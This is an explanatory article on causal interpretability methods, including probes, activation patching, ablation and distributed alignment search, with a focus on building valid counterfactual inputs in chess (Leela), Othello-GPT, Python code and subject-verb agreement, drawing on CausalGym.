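# Building valid counterfactual inputs for causal interpretability in chess, Othello, code and grammar

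## How researchers test a network by swapping in activations from a second input

Researchers in causal interpretability change a neural network's input, or the numbers inside the network as it runs, and measure how the output changes. From many of these experiments, they try to work out which parts of the network hold which information and what the network does with it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network's choice depends on what stands on h6. The researcher can't tell from this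 position alone, because any fact about it might be responsible. They need a second position in which h6 is different and as little else as possible has changed. An input altered in this way is called a counterfactual input, and it is meant to show what the network would have done had one thing been different.

Making a valid second input is harder than it sounds. Adding a piece to a chessboard may give a position that no game can reach, changing a word may make a sentence ungrammatical, and changing a line of code may stop a program from running. A network's behaviour on such an input may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones.

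### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Leela's network and most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into positions. A language model has one position for each word or piece of a word, and Leela has one for each of the 64 squares. At every position the network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers (Leela has 15), and the components of each layer read from the stream and add their output back to it (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each position separately. After the last layer, the network computes a score, or logit, for every possible output and converts the logits into probabilities. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces on a given input.

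### Why a successful probe is not enough

The simplest way to check whether a network's activations encode a property, such as the contents of a board square, is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain that information.

A probe can show that a network encodes a piece of information without showing that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small network that adds three whole numbers, i, j and k. Three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the middle unit and multiplies the other two by zero. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly on every input, but overwriting that unit with any other number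 would leave the output at 6.

Trained networks have the same gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket means finding the latest opening bracket that is still unclosed. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, but deleting the directions the depth probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. When the researchers blocked the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further interventions on the vectors from which the attention head computes its links indicated that the depth and distance directions do help to steer this link, so the network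 probably does use them, even though deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy.

Probes mislead in other ways too. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the network's task does not require. Such a property may be encoded only because it accompanies something else, and the paper takes this as a reason to distinguish what a network encodes from what it relies on. A probe may also memorise which label goes with each word. The usual check, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is a control task that gives words random labels and measures how well the probe learns them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by other means, chiefly causal interventions.

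### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching, the standard intervention of this kind, replaces one internal value of a network during a run with the value it takes on another input, and measures the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with a clean input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and an altered version called the corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in".

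1. In the clean run, the network processes the clean input, and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the network processes the corrupted input, and the researcher records the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the network processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

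If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" in the third run, the component carried information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest.

Patching clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Jenner and colleagues used noising on Leela. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show that the two methods can find different components. Suppose component C responds only when A and B both carry the right signal. Restoring just one of them in a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still wrong, so denoising misses both. Corrupting either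 one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising finds both A and B, while noising misses them.

Real networks contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables another head and then take over part of its work. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Noising the first head therefore understates its importance. Denoising can also mislead, because a late component's clean activation was computed from clean values in everything before it. Restoring that activation can bring back the behaviour even when earlier components were indispensable.

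Patching can also reveal effects that a probe misses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count objects, then ran it on a picture of two objects and on the same picture with one removed. In the middle layers, they copied the activation of the object that both pictures share from the two-object run into the one-object run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, probes on object positions were over 90% accurate, but patching those positions did not change the answer.

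### Measuring the effect in log odds

Jenner and colleagues measured each patch by the change in the log odds of the best move. A move that the network gives probability p has log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). One of their patches lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a move that began at 50%, a drop of that size cuts the odds from 1 to e<sup>−1.88</sup>, or about 0.153, so the probability falls to 0.153 / 1.153, about 13%. A move that began at 99% would fall only to 94%.

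Raw probability is best avoided because it responds unevenly to equal changes in a logit. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are close to linear in the stream, so a component tends to shift a logit by a set amount whatever the others have contributed. Adding 2 to a logit always adds exactly 2 to the log odds, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

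Language-model researchers often use the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. It equals the log odds when those are the only two answers. Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. Scores near the middle of that scale can mislead. If the clean run favours "Paris" as strongly as the corrupted run favours "Rome", a patch that merely damages the output and leaves the two answers level scores 0.5. Researchers can detect this by checking each answer's logit separately.

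### The patching effect and what it leaves out

A single pair proves little, so researchers average over many. In a form close to that of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the patching effect of component i is

$$\mathrm{PE}_i(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim Q}\Big[\, m\big(f(x \mid a_i \leftarrow a_i(x'))\big) - m\big(f(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here f is the network, a<sub>i</sub>(x′) is the activation of component i on input x′, m is the output measure, such as log odds, and Q is the distribution from which the researcher draws pairs (x, x′). The first term is the result on x when component i takes its value from x′, and the second is the result on x without the swap. This is called noising when x is clean and x′ is corrupted, and denoising when they are exchanged. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the average as the component's contribution, so a component with a positive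 effect on half the pairs and an equal negative effect on the rest has a contribution of zero.

What patching finds depends on which pairs of inputs are used. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between this prompt and its Italian translation locates where the network stores the language of the sentence, while patching between it and "The Louvre is in" locates where the network handles the landmark. The two results don't contradict each other. A claim that some head "matters" is therefore incomplete unless the pairs are specified, and it may not hold for other kinds of pairs.

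The formula can also miss important components. If a component has the same activation on x and x′, the patch replaces a value with itself, so the two terms are equal and the effect is exactly zero. Take "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", another of Heimersheim and Nanda's pairs. Patching finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses any that register "political leader" or "the answer is a country", though the network could hardly answer without them. A zero therefore means that the component did not respond to this particular change, or that its response made no difference to the output.

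Patching does not detect the many computations that the two inputs share, and researchers deliberately use this to screen those computations out. The benefit disappears if the inputs differ too much. Jenner and colleagues note that a very different chess position would change activations in many components at once, so patching would reveal nothing specific about look-ahead, the mechanism they were studying.

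Ablation removes a component's contribution without requiring a carefully matched second input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation gives it the value it takes on another input from a chosen distribution, and researchers average the effect over many draws. Zero is an arbitrary value and can push the network into internal states unlike those that occur on ordinary data. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard the other two methods as more principled and observe that both delete only the information that varies across the dataset. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling ablation averages the effects of real activations.

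### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

A patching effect shows that a component matters for some difference between inputs, but not which variable the component holds. Researchers can test that with an interchange intervention. Many papers use this term as a synonym for activation patching, but here it has a narrower sense. The researcher writes down a causal model, a simple algorithm that might explain the network. They then take the part of the network's internal state thought to hold one of the causal model's variables, replace it with the activations from a second input, and check whether the output matches the causal model's prediction.

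Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the example of adding three numbers. Their causal model first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If S takes its value from the source, the model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A network that follows this algorithm should also output 12 when the researcher copies the corresponding activation from the source run into the base run. Their small network with the idle unit fails this test because the swap changes its first unit from 3 to 9 but the output stays at 6, even though the probe had given that unit a perfect score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

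The researcher must know what to swap, and a variable may not be confined to its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two neurons. The network answers "true" when both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs through 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.8. In the example, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Giving the first input its source value should produce "true", but swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". This swap fails because the variable is spread over both neurons. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates again, the network answers "true".

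Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. It rotates the activations from both runs, replaces chosen dimensions of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back into the network. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, lightly adapted, the new activation is

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

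where R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix that keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the rest to zero. The causal model supplies the correct output for each swap. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, then adjusts R until the network's outputs match, while the network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method the researcher sets the number of dimensions to swap; an extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that too.

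On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, or one of each, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 on its training swaps. The best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and chance was about 0.50. High scores need careful interpretation, however. In a language task, DAS also scored 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger, Wu and colleagues then found that the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so it stored the two words rather than the relation between them. They also tried DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It gained nothing on small networks, but its accuracy rose once the internal layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search.

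DAS still takes its source values from a second input, so the choice of pairs matters as much as in ordinary patching. Researchers produce counterfactuals in three ways. They can construct minimal pairs, in which two inputs differ in one chosen property and as little else as possible. They can use a rules engine or a simulator, a program that holds the true state of the environment, applies its rules and produces the observations the network receives. They can also make a latent intervention, a direct edit to the network's internal state that requires no altered input.

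## What counts as a valid edit in chess, Othello, code and grammar

Each of these methods needs a standard for which altered inputs are acceptable. Researchers usually call them "valid", but the word covers several properties, and an input can have some without the others. In chess alone, the word has two meanings. FIDE (2022), the International Chess Federation, defines an illegal position as one that no series of legal moves could have reached. The `is_valid` function in the python-chess library checks only some basic requirements, and its documentation says that a position can meet them all without being reachable.

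Five properties matter for a counterfactual input:

- It is well-formed if it has the format that the network or a parser accepts.
- It is rule-valid if it passes a static check, which looks at the input as it stands and ignores how it came about.
- It is reachable if a sequence of legal steps leads to it from the starting state.
- It is typical if it resembles the network's training data.
- It is specific if the edit changed the intended variable and nothing else that could affect the output.

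A reachable position is also well-formed and rule-valid, provided the checker has no errors. Few other guarantees hold.

### A chess position that passes a legality check but cannot arise

Suppose White still has all eight pawns, including those on b2 and d2, and has a dark-squared bishop on g5. The position looks ordinary, but FIDE's rules for moving the pieces make it impossible:

1. White's dark-squared bishop starts on c1. Bishops move diagonally and can't jump, so it can only leave through b2 or d2.
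2. Pawns only move forwards. A white pawn on b2 or d2 has therefore stood there since the start, and the original bishop never left c1.
3. The only other source of a bishop is promotion, which replaces a pawn that reaches the far side of the board. All eight pawns are still there, so none has promoted.

The tests listed in the python-chess documentation would not flag this position. They check for missing or surplus kings, pawns on the first or last rank, impossible castling or en passant rights, impossible checks, and more material than promotion can account for. The material test counts dark-squared and light-squared bishops separately but does not check their exact squares, and eight pawns with one dark-squared bishop is normal material.

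An automatic search can easily create such a position. Jenner and colleagues used one kind of edit that moves any non-pawn piece to any empty square. They discarded illegal states, such as positions where the player who has just moved is in check. A filter that tested only for faults of that kind would let a bishop jump from c1 to g5 over its own pawns.

Leela's input format allows arrays that don't describe a chess position. It includes 12 grids, one for each type of piece in each colour, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands. An array could therefore have a pawn and a rook both on h6, and the network would still process it.

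An edit can also be legal in every sense without being specific. Under FIDE's rules, White loses the right to castle with a rook that has moved, so a researcher who moves White's rook off h1 while White still has the right to castle kingside must also remove that right. Leela receives castling rights as values repeated on all 64 squares, so removing it changes the transformer's input for every square, even though only one piece moved.

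Whether an input is reachable also depends on what the network is given. Smythe's *Illegal Positions* describes an opening in which Black illegally moves a knight from g8 to c5 and back while White plays d4 and e4. The final board is reachable, since the knight could have gone to f6 and back, but the list of moves is not legal. A network given the moves would have the illegal ones in its input, but a network given only the current board would not. The original Leela takes eight board states as input. Jenner and colleagues judged that altered histories would be much harder to generate than altered boards, so they finetuned the network to work without history.

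### In Othello, changing one move alters at least two squares

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue games of Othello with legal moves. Its input is a list of tokens, each naming the square where a player placed a disc. The input does not include the board or the colours of the discs.

Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank the opponent, which means enclosing a row of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. The enclosed discs then change colour. Suppose the game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first.

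| Moves | Is White's e3 legal? | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| d3, e3 | Yes | Black on d3, d4, d5; White on e3, e4, e5 |
| c4, e3 | Yes | Black on c4, d4, d5; White on e3, e4, e5 |
| f5, e3 | No | None that the rules define |

Black opens with d3, which encloses d4 against d5 and turns d4 black. White replies with e3, which encloses e4 against e5 and turns e4 white. If Black opens with c4 instead, it encloses d4 against e4, and e3 is still legal because it encloses e4 against e5. The two final boards differ on c4 and d3. If Black opens with f5, however, e5 turns black and White has only d4 left. White can't then play e3, because the only black disc next to it is on e4, and that column continues through the black disc on e5 to an empty square, so White would enclose nothing. White's legal replies are d6, f4 and f6.

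The first two boards differ in two squares, the fewest that changing one move can produce. In a legal game, the occupied squares are the four in the centre and every square in the move list. Replacing one move empties the old square and fills a new one, which can't appear elsewhere in the list because nobody can play on an occupied square. At least two squares therefore differ, and more can differ because other discs may change colour.

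Altering a single disc takes at least two changes to the move list. For example, swapping White's two moves in d3, c3, f5, e3 gives d3, e3, f5, c3. Every move is legal in both games, and the same eight squares end up occupied. The final boards differ only on d4, which is white after the first game and black after the second. White's c3 flips d4 in the first game because White holds e5, but in the second game Black has taken e5 before White plays c3, so d4 stays black. Reordering moves can also leave the final board unchanged, as with d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3.

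*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal Othello moves into three classes: playing on an occupied square, failing to outflank (as e3 does after f5), and playing out of turn. Changing a move may also change who plays the later ones, because a player with no legal move is skipped. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no token for a skip, so an edit that creates or removes one reassigns the moves that follow to the other player.

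A replay program with the wrong starting layout would reject every game at its first move. Li and colleagues list the possible opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which belong to the mirror image of the layout above.

### Names and types in a program

Programs have similar ties between their parts. This one, in Python, prints 6:

```
count = 3
double = count * 2
print(double)
```

Suppose a researcher renames `double` to `total` in the last line only. The program still parses, but it stops with an error because `total` is undefined. If the researcher renames both occurrences, the program still prints 6, but the text has changed in two places. If the new name were a random string of letters, the program would still run but would look unlike most code that people write.

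Changing 3 to "3", with quotation marks, turns the number into text. Python multiplies text by repeating it, so the program prints 33. It runs without an error, but the edit has changed the value's type and the meaning of the multiplication sign. If the second line added 2 instead of multiplying by it, the same edit would stop the program. Java variables have declared types, so the compiler would reject text in a whole-number variable before the program ran.

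Reachability applies to the values that variables take while a program runs. A program can't enter a block headed `if x > 0` with x equal to −1, even though −1 is a valid integer. A researcher who edits a program's execution trace can create such a state without breaking any type rule.

### Agreement between subject and verb

In "The author near the senators is good", changing "author" to "authors" requires changing "is" to "are". In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) needed pairs in which both sentences were grammatical to study how a language model turns a difference in its input into the matching difference in its output. They ended the input just before the verb and had the model predict it. The inputs "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" differ in one word, and each is a grammatical beginning of a sentence.

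This doesn't work for every construction. Arora and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences with nested clauses because they couldn't generate grammatical pairs from them. They also manually removed words that would have made other sentences doubtful.

Two sentences can both be grammatical and still differ in more than the feature being studied. One item in the SyntaxGym collection has two grammatical versions, "The author near the senators is good" and "The authors near the senator are good". Both nouns change, so patching between these sentences could pick up the number of either noun. When Arora and colleagues adapted the collection, they held the second noun constant.

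### Why a variable often cannot change alone

Even the CausalGym pair changes more than the subject's number. The two nouns differ in number in "The author near the senators" but match in "The authors near the senators". No edit can change only the subject's number, only the other noun's number, or only whether the two match, because any two of these properties determine the third. The SyntaxGym pair keeps the mismatch but changes the second noun's number along with the subject's. A researcher who uses both pairs has better grounds for attributing a result to the subject's number, because it is the only one of the three properties that changes in both.

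The same problem arises whenever a rule makes one variable depend on another. If the rule is b = g(a), and changing a changes g(a), then no valid input can combine the new a with the old b. The researcher can change both variables and measure their joint effect, or change a alone and give the network an input that breaks the rule. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the dependent variable, the verb, into the output, but this method requires a variable that comes last.

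Many rules are looser and only exclude certain combinations. For example, the bishop can reach g5 if the researcher also moves the pawn from d2 to d3. This makes the history valid but adds a second change, which may itself affect the network.

The rules also make it unclear what "one thing different" means. In Othello, a researcher could change the move d3 to c4 and replay the game to see what follows, or change the colour of the disc on d4 and hold every other disc fixed to isolate one fact about the board. A network could respond differently to these two changes, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

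### What each check can miss

Parsers check only format. For example, python-chess can read a position written in FEN, a standard one-line text notation, and reports an error if the syntax is wrong, but separate functions check whether the position follows the rules of chess.

Replaying a list of moves from the start of the game shows whether the list is legal, as long as the program checks every move. The basic `push` function in python-chess does not check, so it would play Smythe's knight move from g8 to c5. The function `push_uci`, which reads a move from text, rejects illegal moves except the "null move", which passes the turn and is not allowed in a real game.

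A board is harder to check without its history, because someone must either find a proof game, which is a legal game that ends in that position, or rule out every possible game. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether a position is reachable is PSPACE-complete on n × n boards. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the board, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

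The proof concerns boards of unlimited size, but people can determine whether individual positions on the ordinary board are reachable. Laight and Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, discuss an estimate based on two million random positions. For each one, Tromp and several collaborators, using software by Peter Österlund, produced either a proof game (a legal game that reaches the position) or a proof that the position is impossible. The positions came from a set that contains every reachable position and already respects the main limits on pawns and promotions, yet only a little over 5% of the set is reachable. Tromp's outline of how the set was built has no step for removing impossible checks, which a static checker would catch, so this figure doesn't give an error rate for static checkers. A position one edit away from a real game is also probably much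 more likely to be reachable than a random one.

Proofs of impossibility can also contain mistakes. In *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp acknowledged that one of 381 such proof sketches might contain an oversight and offered $64 for a proof game refuting any of them.

Compilers check syntax and, in many languages, names and types, but not whether an edit changed what the researcher intended. Tests can check this, but only for the values tested. Replacing the multiplication sign with a plus sign in the program above changes its output from 6 to 5. If `count` were 2, both versions would print 4, and a test would miss the edit.

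Researchers can ask speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Speakers often overlook the error in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" because a plural noun comes right before the verb. They also tend to reject "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which is grammatical but very hard to follow. Their judgments therefore reflect ease of reading as well as grammar.

The probability a network assigns to an input is a convenient measure of how typical the input is, but a poor test of whether it follows the rules. Li and colleagues found that the top prediction of an Othello-GPT trained on random legal games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a version trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues found that even in the version trained on random games, the average probability of an illegal move rose to 7.1% near the end of the game. Language models make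 such errors too. Arora and colleagues found that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was right on 89% of their examples, where guessing would give 50%. Selecting inputs by the network's own probabilities also favours those it handles well, and may remove the failures that a researcher needs to see.

A replay has the opposite weakness, because it accepts any legal game, however unusual. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on the championship version of Othello-GPT. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, the network then produced mostly invalid games. It had learned from expert play and performed badly in positions that experts seldom reach.

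The network's output may not show that an input is impossible. Leela sets the scores of illegal moves to minus infinity before it computes probabilities, so its output always looks like a choice among legal moves. Internal activations can help a little. Cao and colleagues measured how far Othello-GPT's residual stream shifted from one move to the next and built a score from changes in the size of those shifts. The score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, which is too unreliable to vet individual inputs.

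Specificity has no standard test. A researcher can write a program that compares both inputs on a list of properties, but it won't detect a difference in a property that nobody thought to list.

### When an unreachable input is a fair test

Researchers sometimes use impossible inputs on purpose. Li and colleagues tested edits to Othello-GPT's internal board on 1,000 cases with reachable boards and 1,000 with unreachable ones. They intended the unreachable boards as a stringent test, since these are far from anything in the training data. A network that has learned the general outflanking rule should apply it to any arrangement of discs, even one that no game produces. If it had only memorised which moves tend to follow which openings, it would have no basis for predicting legal moves on such boards.

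Such a test is fair only if the correct answer is defined. The outflanking rule determines the legal moves on any Othello board, however the discs got there, but the rules don't specify whether the white disc stays on e3 after f5 and an illegal e3. A researcher who feeds this list to Othello-GPT must invent a convention, and the network could reasonably follow a different one. Because illegal lists don't define a board and legal lists always lead to reachable ones, Li and colleagues had to edit activations to present unreachable boards.

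A program that crashes is a good input for testing whether a language model can predict crashes. For the program with a single renamed use of `double`, the correct answer is an undefined-name error.

Success on impossible inputs is usually more informative than failure. If the network answers correctly, it probably didn't rely on memorised games, although an internal edit may have worked through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Failure could mean that the network never learned the general rule, or that the strange input disrupted another part of the computation. Testing equally large edits that produce reachable positions helps to separate these explanations.

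Researchers can also test whether a model has learned a general rule using only legal games. Li and colleagues trained another Othello-GPT after removing every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorised sequences of moves. Some of the board positions may still have appeared in training, though, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

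The impossible bishop on g5 can be a fair test in the same way. A bishop attacks along its diagonals however it got there, so the position can show whether Leela recognises those attacks. The position is less useful for measuring how much Leela relies on them in real games, because White's dark-squared bishop is always on c1 or off the board when the pawns are still on b2 and d2 and there have been no promotions. The network may have learned to use that regularity.

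## Minimal pairs in grammar

Researchers build minimal pairs of sentences to test whether a language model follows a grammar rule and to find out how it does so. The two purposes need different pairs.

To test a language model, researchers pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The author near the senators is good" and "The author near the senators are good". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a benchmark released by Warstadt and colleagues in 2020, has 1,000 such pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena.

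A pair like this is little use for tracing how the subject's number reaches the verb. Most current language models process text from left to right, so each activation depends only on the words up to that point. The two sentences are identical until the verb, so their activations are too, and patching one of them changes nothing. From the verb onwards the activations differ, but by then the model is responding to an error already in its input.

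To study the mechanism behind subject-verb agreement, researchers need two grammatical inputs with different correct continuations, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". These inputs differ only in the subject, so a researcher can trace the effect of that difference through the layers to the position where the model predicts the verb.

### How CausalGym turns test suites into pairs

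Arora and colleagues built CausalGym from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of English grammar tests. BLiMP has many more examples, but SyntaxGym's format made it easier to extract pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. Each SyntaxGym suite tests one feature with fewer than 50 items. In the suite that includes the author and the senators, each item has four versions, which combine a singular or plural subject with "is" or "are". The second noun always has the opposite number from the subject. All four versions divide into the same regions, such as subject, preposition, second noun and verb.

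The conversion works as follows:

1. Keep the two grammatical versions of each item.
2. Treat each region as a slot in a template, and pool the words that different items put in that slot.
3. Choose a singular and a plural option for the subject, and record the matching verb as the expected next word for each.
4. Choose one option for every other slot and use it in both inputs.

Mixing words from different items gives enough pairs to train on. CausalGym has 29 tasks, 28 from SyntaxGym and a new one on pronoun gender. A word can take more than one token, so the two inputs in a pair can differ in length. Arora and colleagues therefore align the inputs region by region and patch at the last token of each region.

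### Seven ways to choose what to swap

CausalGym compares methods for finding a single direction in the residual stream that carries the feature. The intervention swaps only the part of the activation that lies along that direction and leaves the rest alone. Its score is a log odds ratio:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

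Here b and s are the base and source inputs, y<sub>b</sub> and y<sub>s</sub> are their correct continuations, and p and p* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. If the model gives "is" four times the probability of "are" before the swap, and "are" four times the probability of "is" after it, the score is ln(4 × 4), or about 2.77. A swap with no effect scores 0.

DAS learns the direction by training on the model's output after the swap, which the other six methods don't use. A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier as the direction, and difference in means subtracts one class's average activation from the other's. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts that difference for the variation within each class. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction of greatest variance, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their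 centres. The sixth method, a random direction, is a baseline.

Because DAS trains on the effect it is supposed to measure, it might create a link that the model doesn't have. Arora and colleagues tested this with a control task that keeps the sentences but replaces the expected verbs with "dog" and "give". No mechanism in the model should connect a singular subject with "dog", so a method that succeeds here has built the connection itself. They subtract the control score from the real one and call the result selectivity. These are the averages over all tasks for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model:

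| Method | Log odds ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has almost three times the probe's raw score but lower selectivity. Selectivity can exceed the raw score because some swaps push the control words the wrong way. DAS was the most selective method on only the three smallest of the nine Pythia models compared. *Perturbation* (2026) cites these results in arguing that methods trained and evaluated on the same measure risk recovering the researcher's hypothesis. Later studies have kept versions of the control. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses arbitrary target words, while *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains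 a second intervention on the same pairs with the labels flipped. Flipping has the advantage of keeping the output words, and so their frequencies, the same.

Swapping the whole activation gives another check, because it involves no training. For example, in one task, "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" should continue with "ever", and the same input starting with "The" should continue with "never". The smallest Pythia model was right only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the whole activation scored 0.10, but DAS scored 5.50 with one direction. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, on which the model was 77% accurate, the scores were close, at 3.28 for the whole activation and 3.47 for DAS.

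In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that DAS typically scores two to three times as high on CausalGym as intervening on the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect on the output. Training DAS to maximize the effect selects such a part, and most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective. A high DAS score on a minimal pair is thus weak evidence about how much of the network's computation happens at that site.

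### Following negation through a sentence

The case studies in CausalGym depend more on where the effects appear than on the size of the scores. One concerns "any", which usually needs a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but not if the first word is "The". Arora and colleagues ran DAS and probing at every layer and region of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The effect of the first word moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later layers, where the model used it to predict the next word.

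Checkpoints saved during training showed this route forming in stages. At step 1,000, information went directly from the first word to the last. The stop at "has" appeared by step 2,000 and the one at "that" by step 3,000. A second case study paired "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of", which needs an object such as "him", with the same text using "who" instead of "that", which doesn't need one. The model again learned a short route first, then added a stop at the main verb after step 10,000.

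DAS found some effect even in the untrained network, so DAS alone can't show when a mechanism first appears. The inferred path is better supported than the scores along it, because DAS and probing largely agreed on which regions mattered, and the path held up when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map for "any" using whole activations.

### Agreement with adjacent and separated subjects

Pairs of this kind predate CausalGym. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) switched the subject between singular and plural in 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. They then set one neuron at a time to its value on the altered prompt and measured how much the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities changed.

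In GPT-2, when the subject was right next to the verb, the effects of the most influential neurons grew towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet, which trains on many orderings of each sentence, showed only one. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms.

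A curve of effects by layer is indirect evidence for that. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found the two patterns in French, German, Dutch and Finnish as well as English. They left open whether the patterns reflect separate mechanisms or one mechanism whose output the model uses in different ways.

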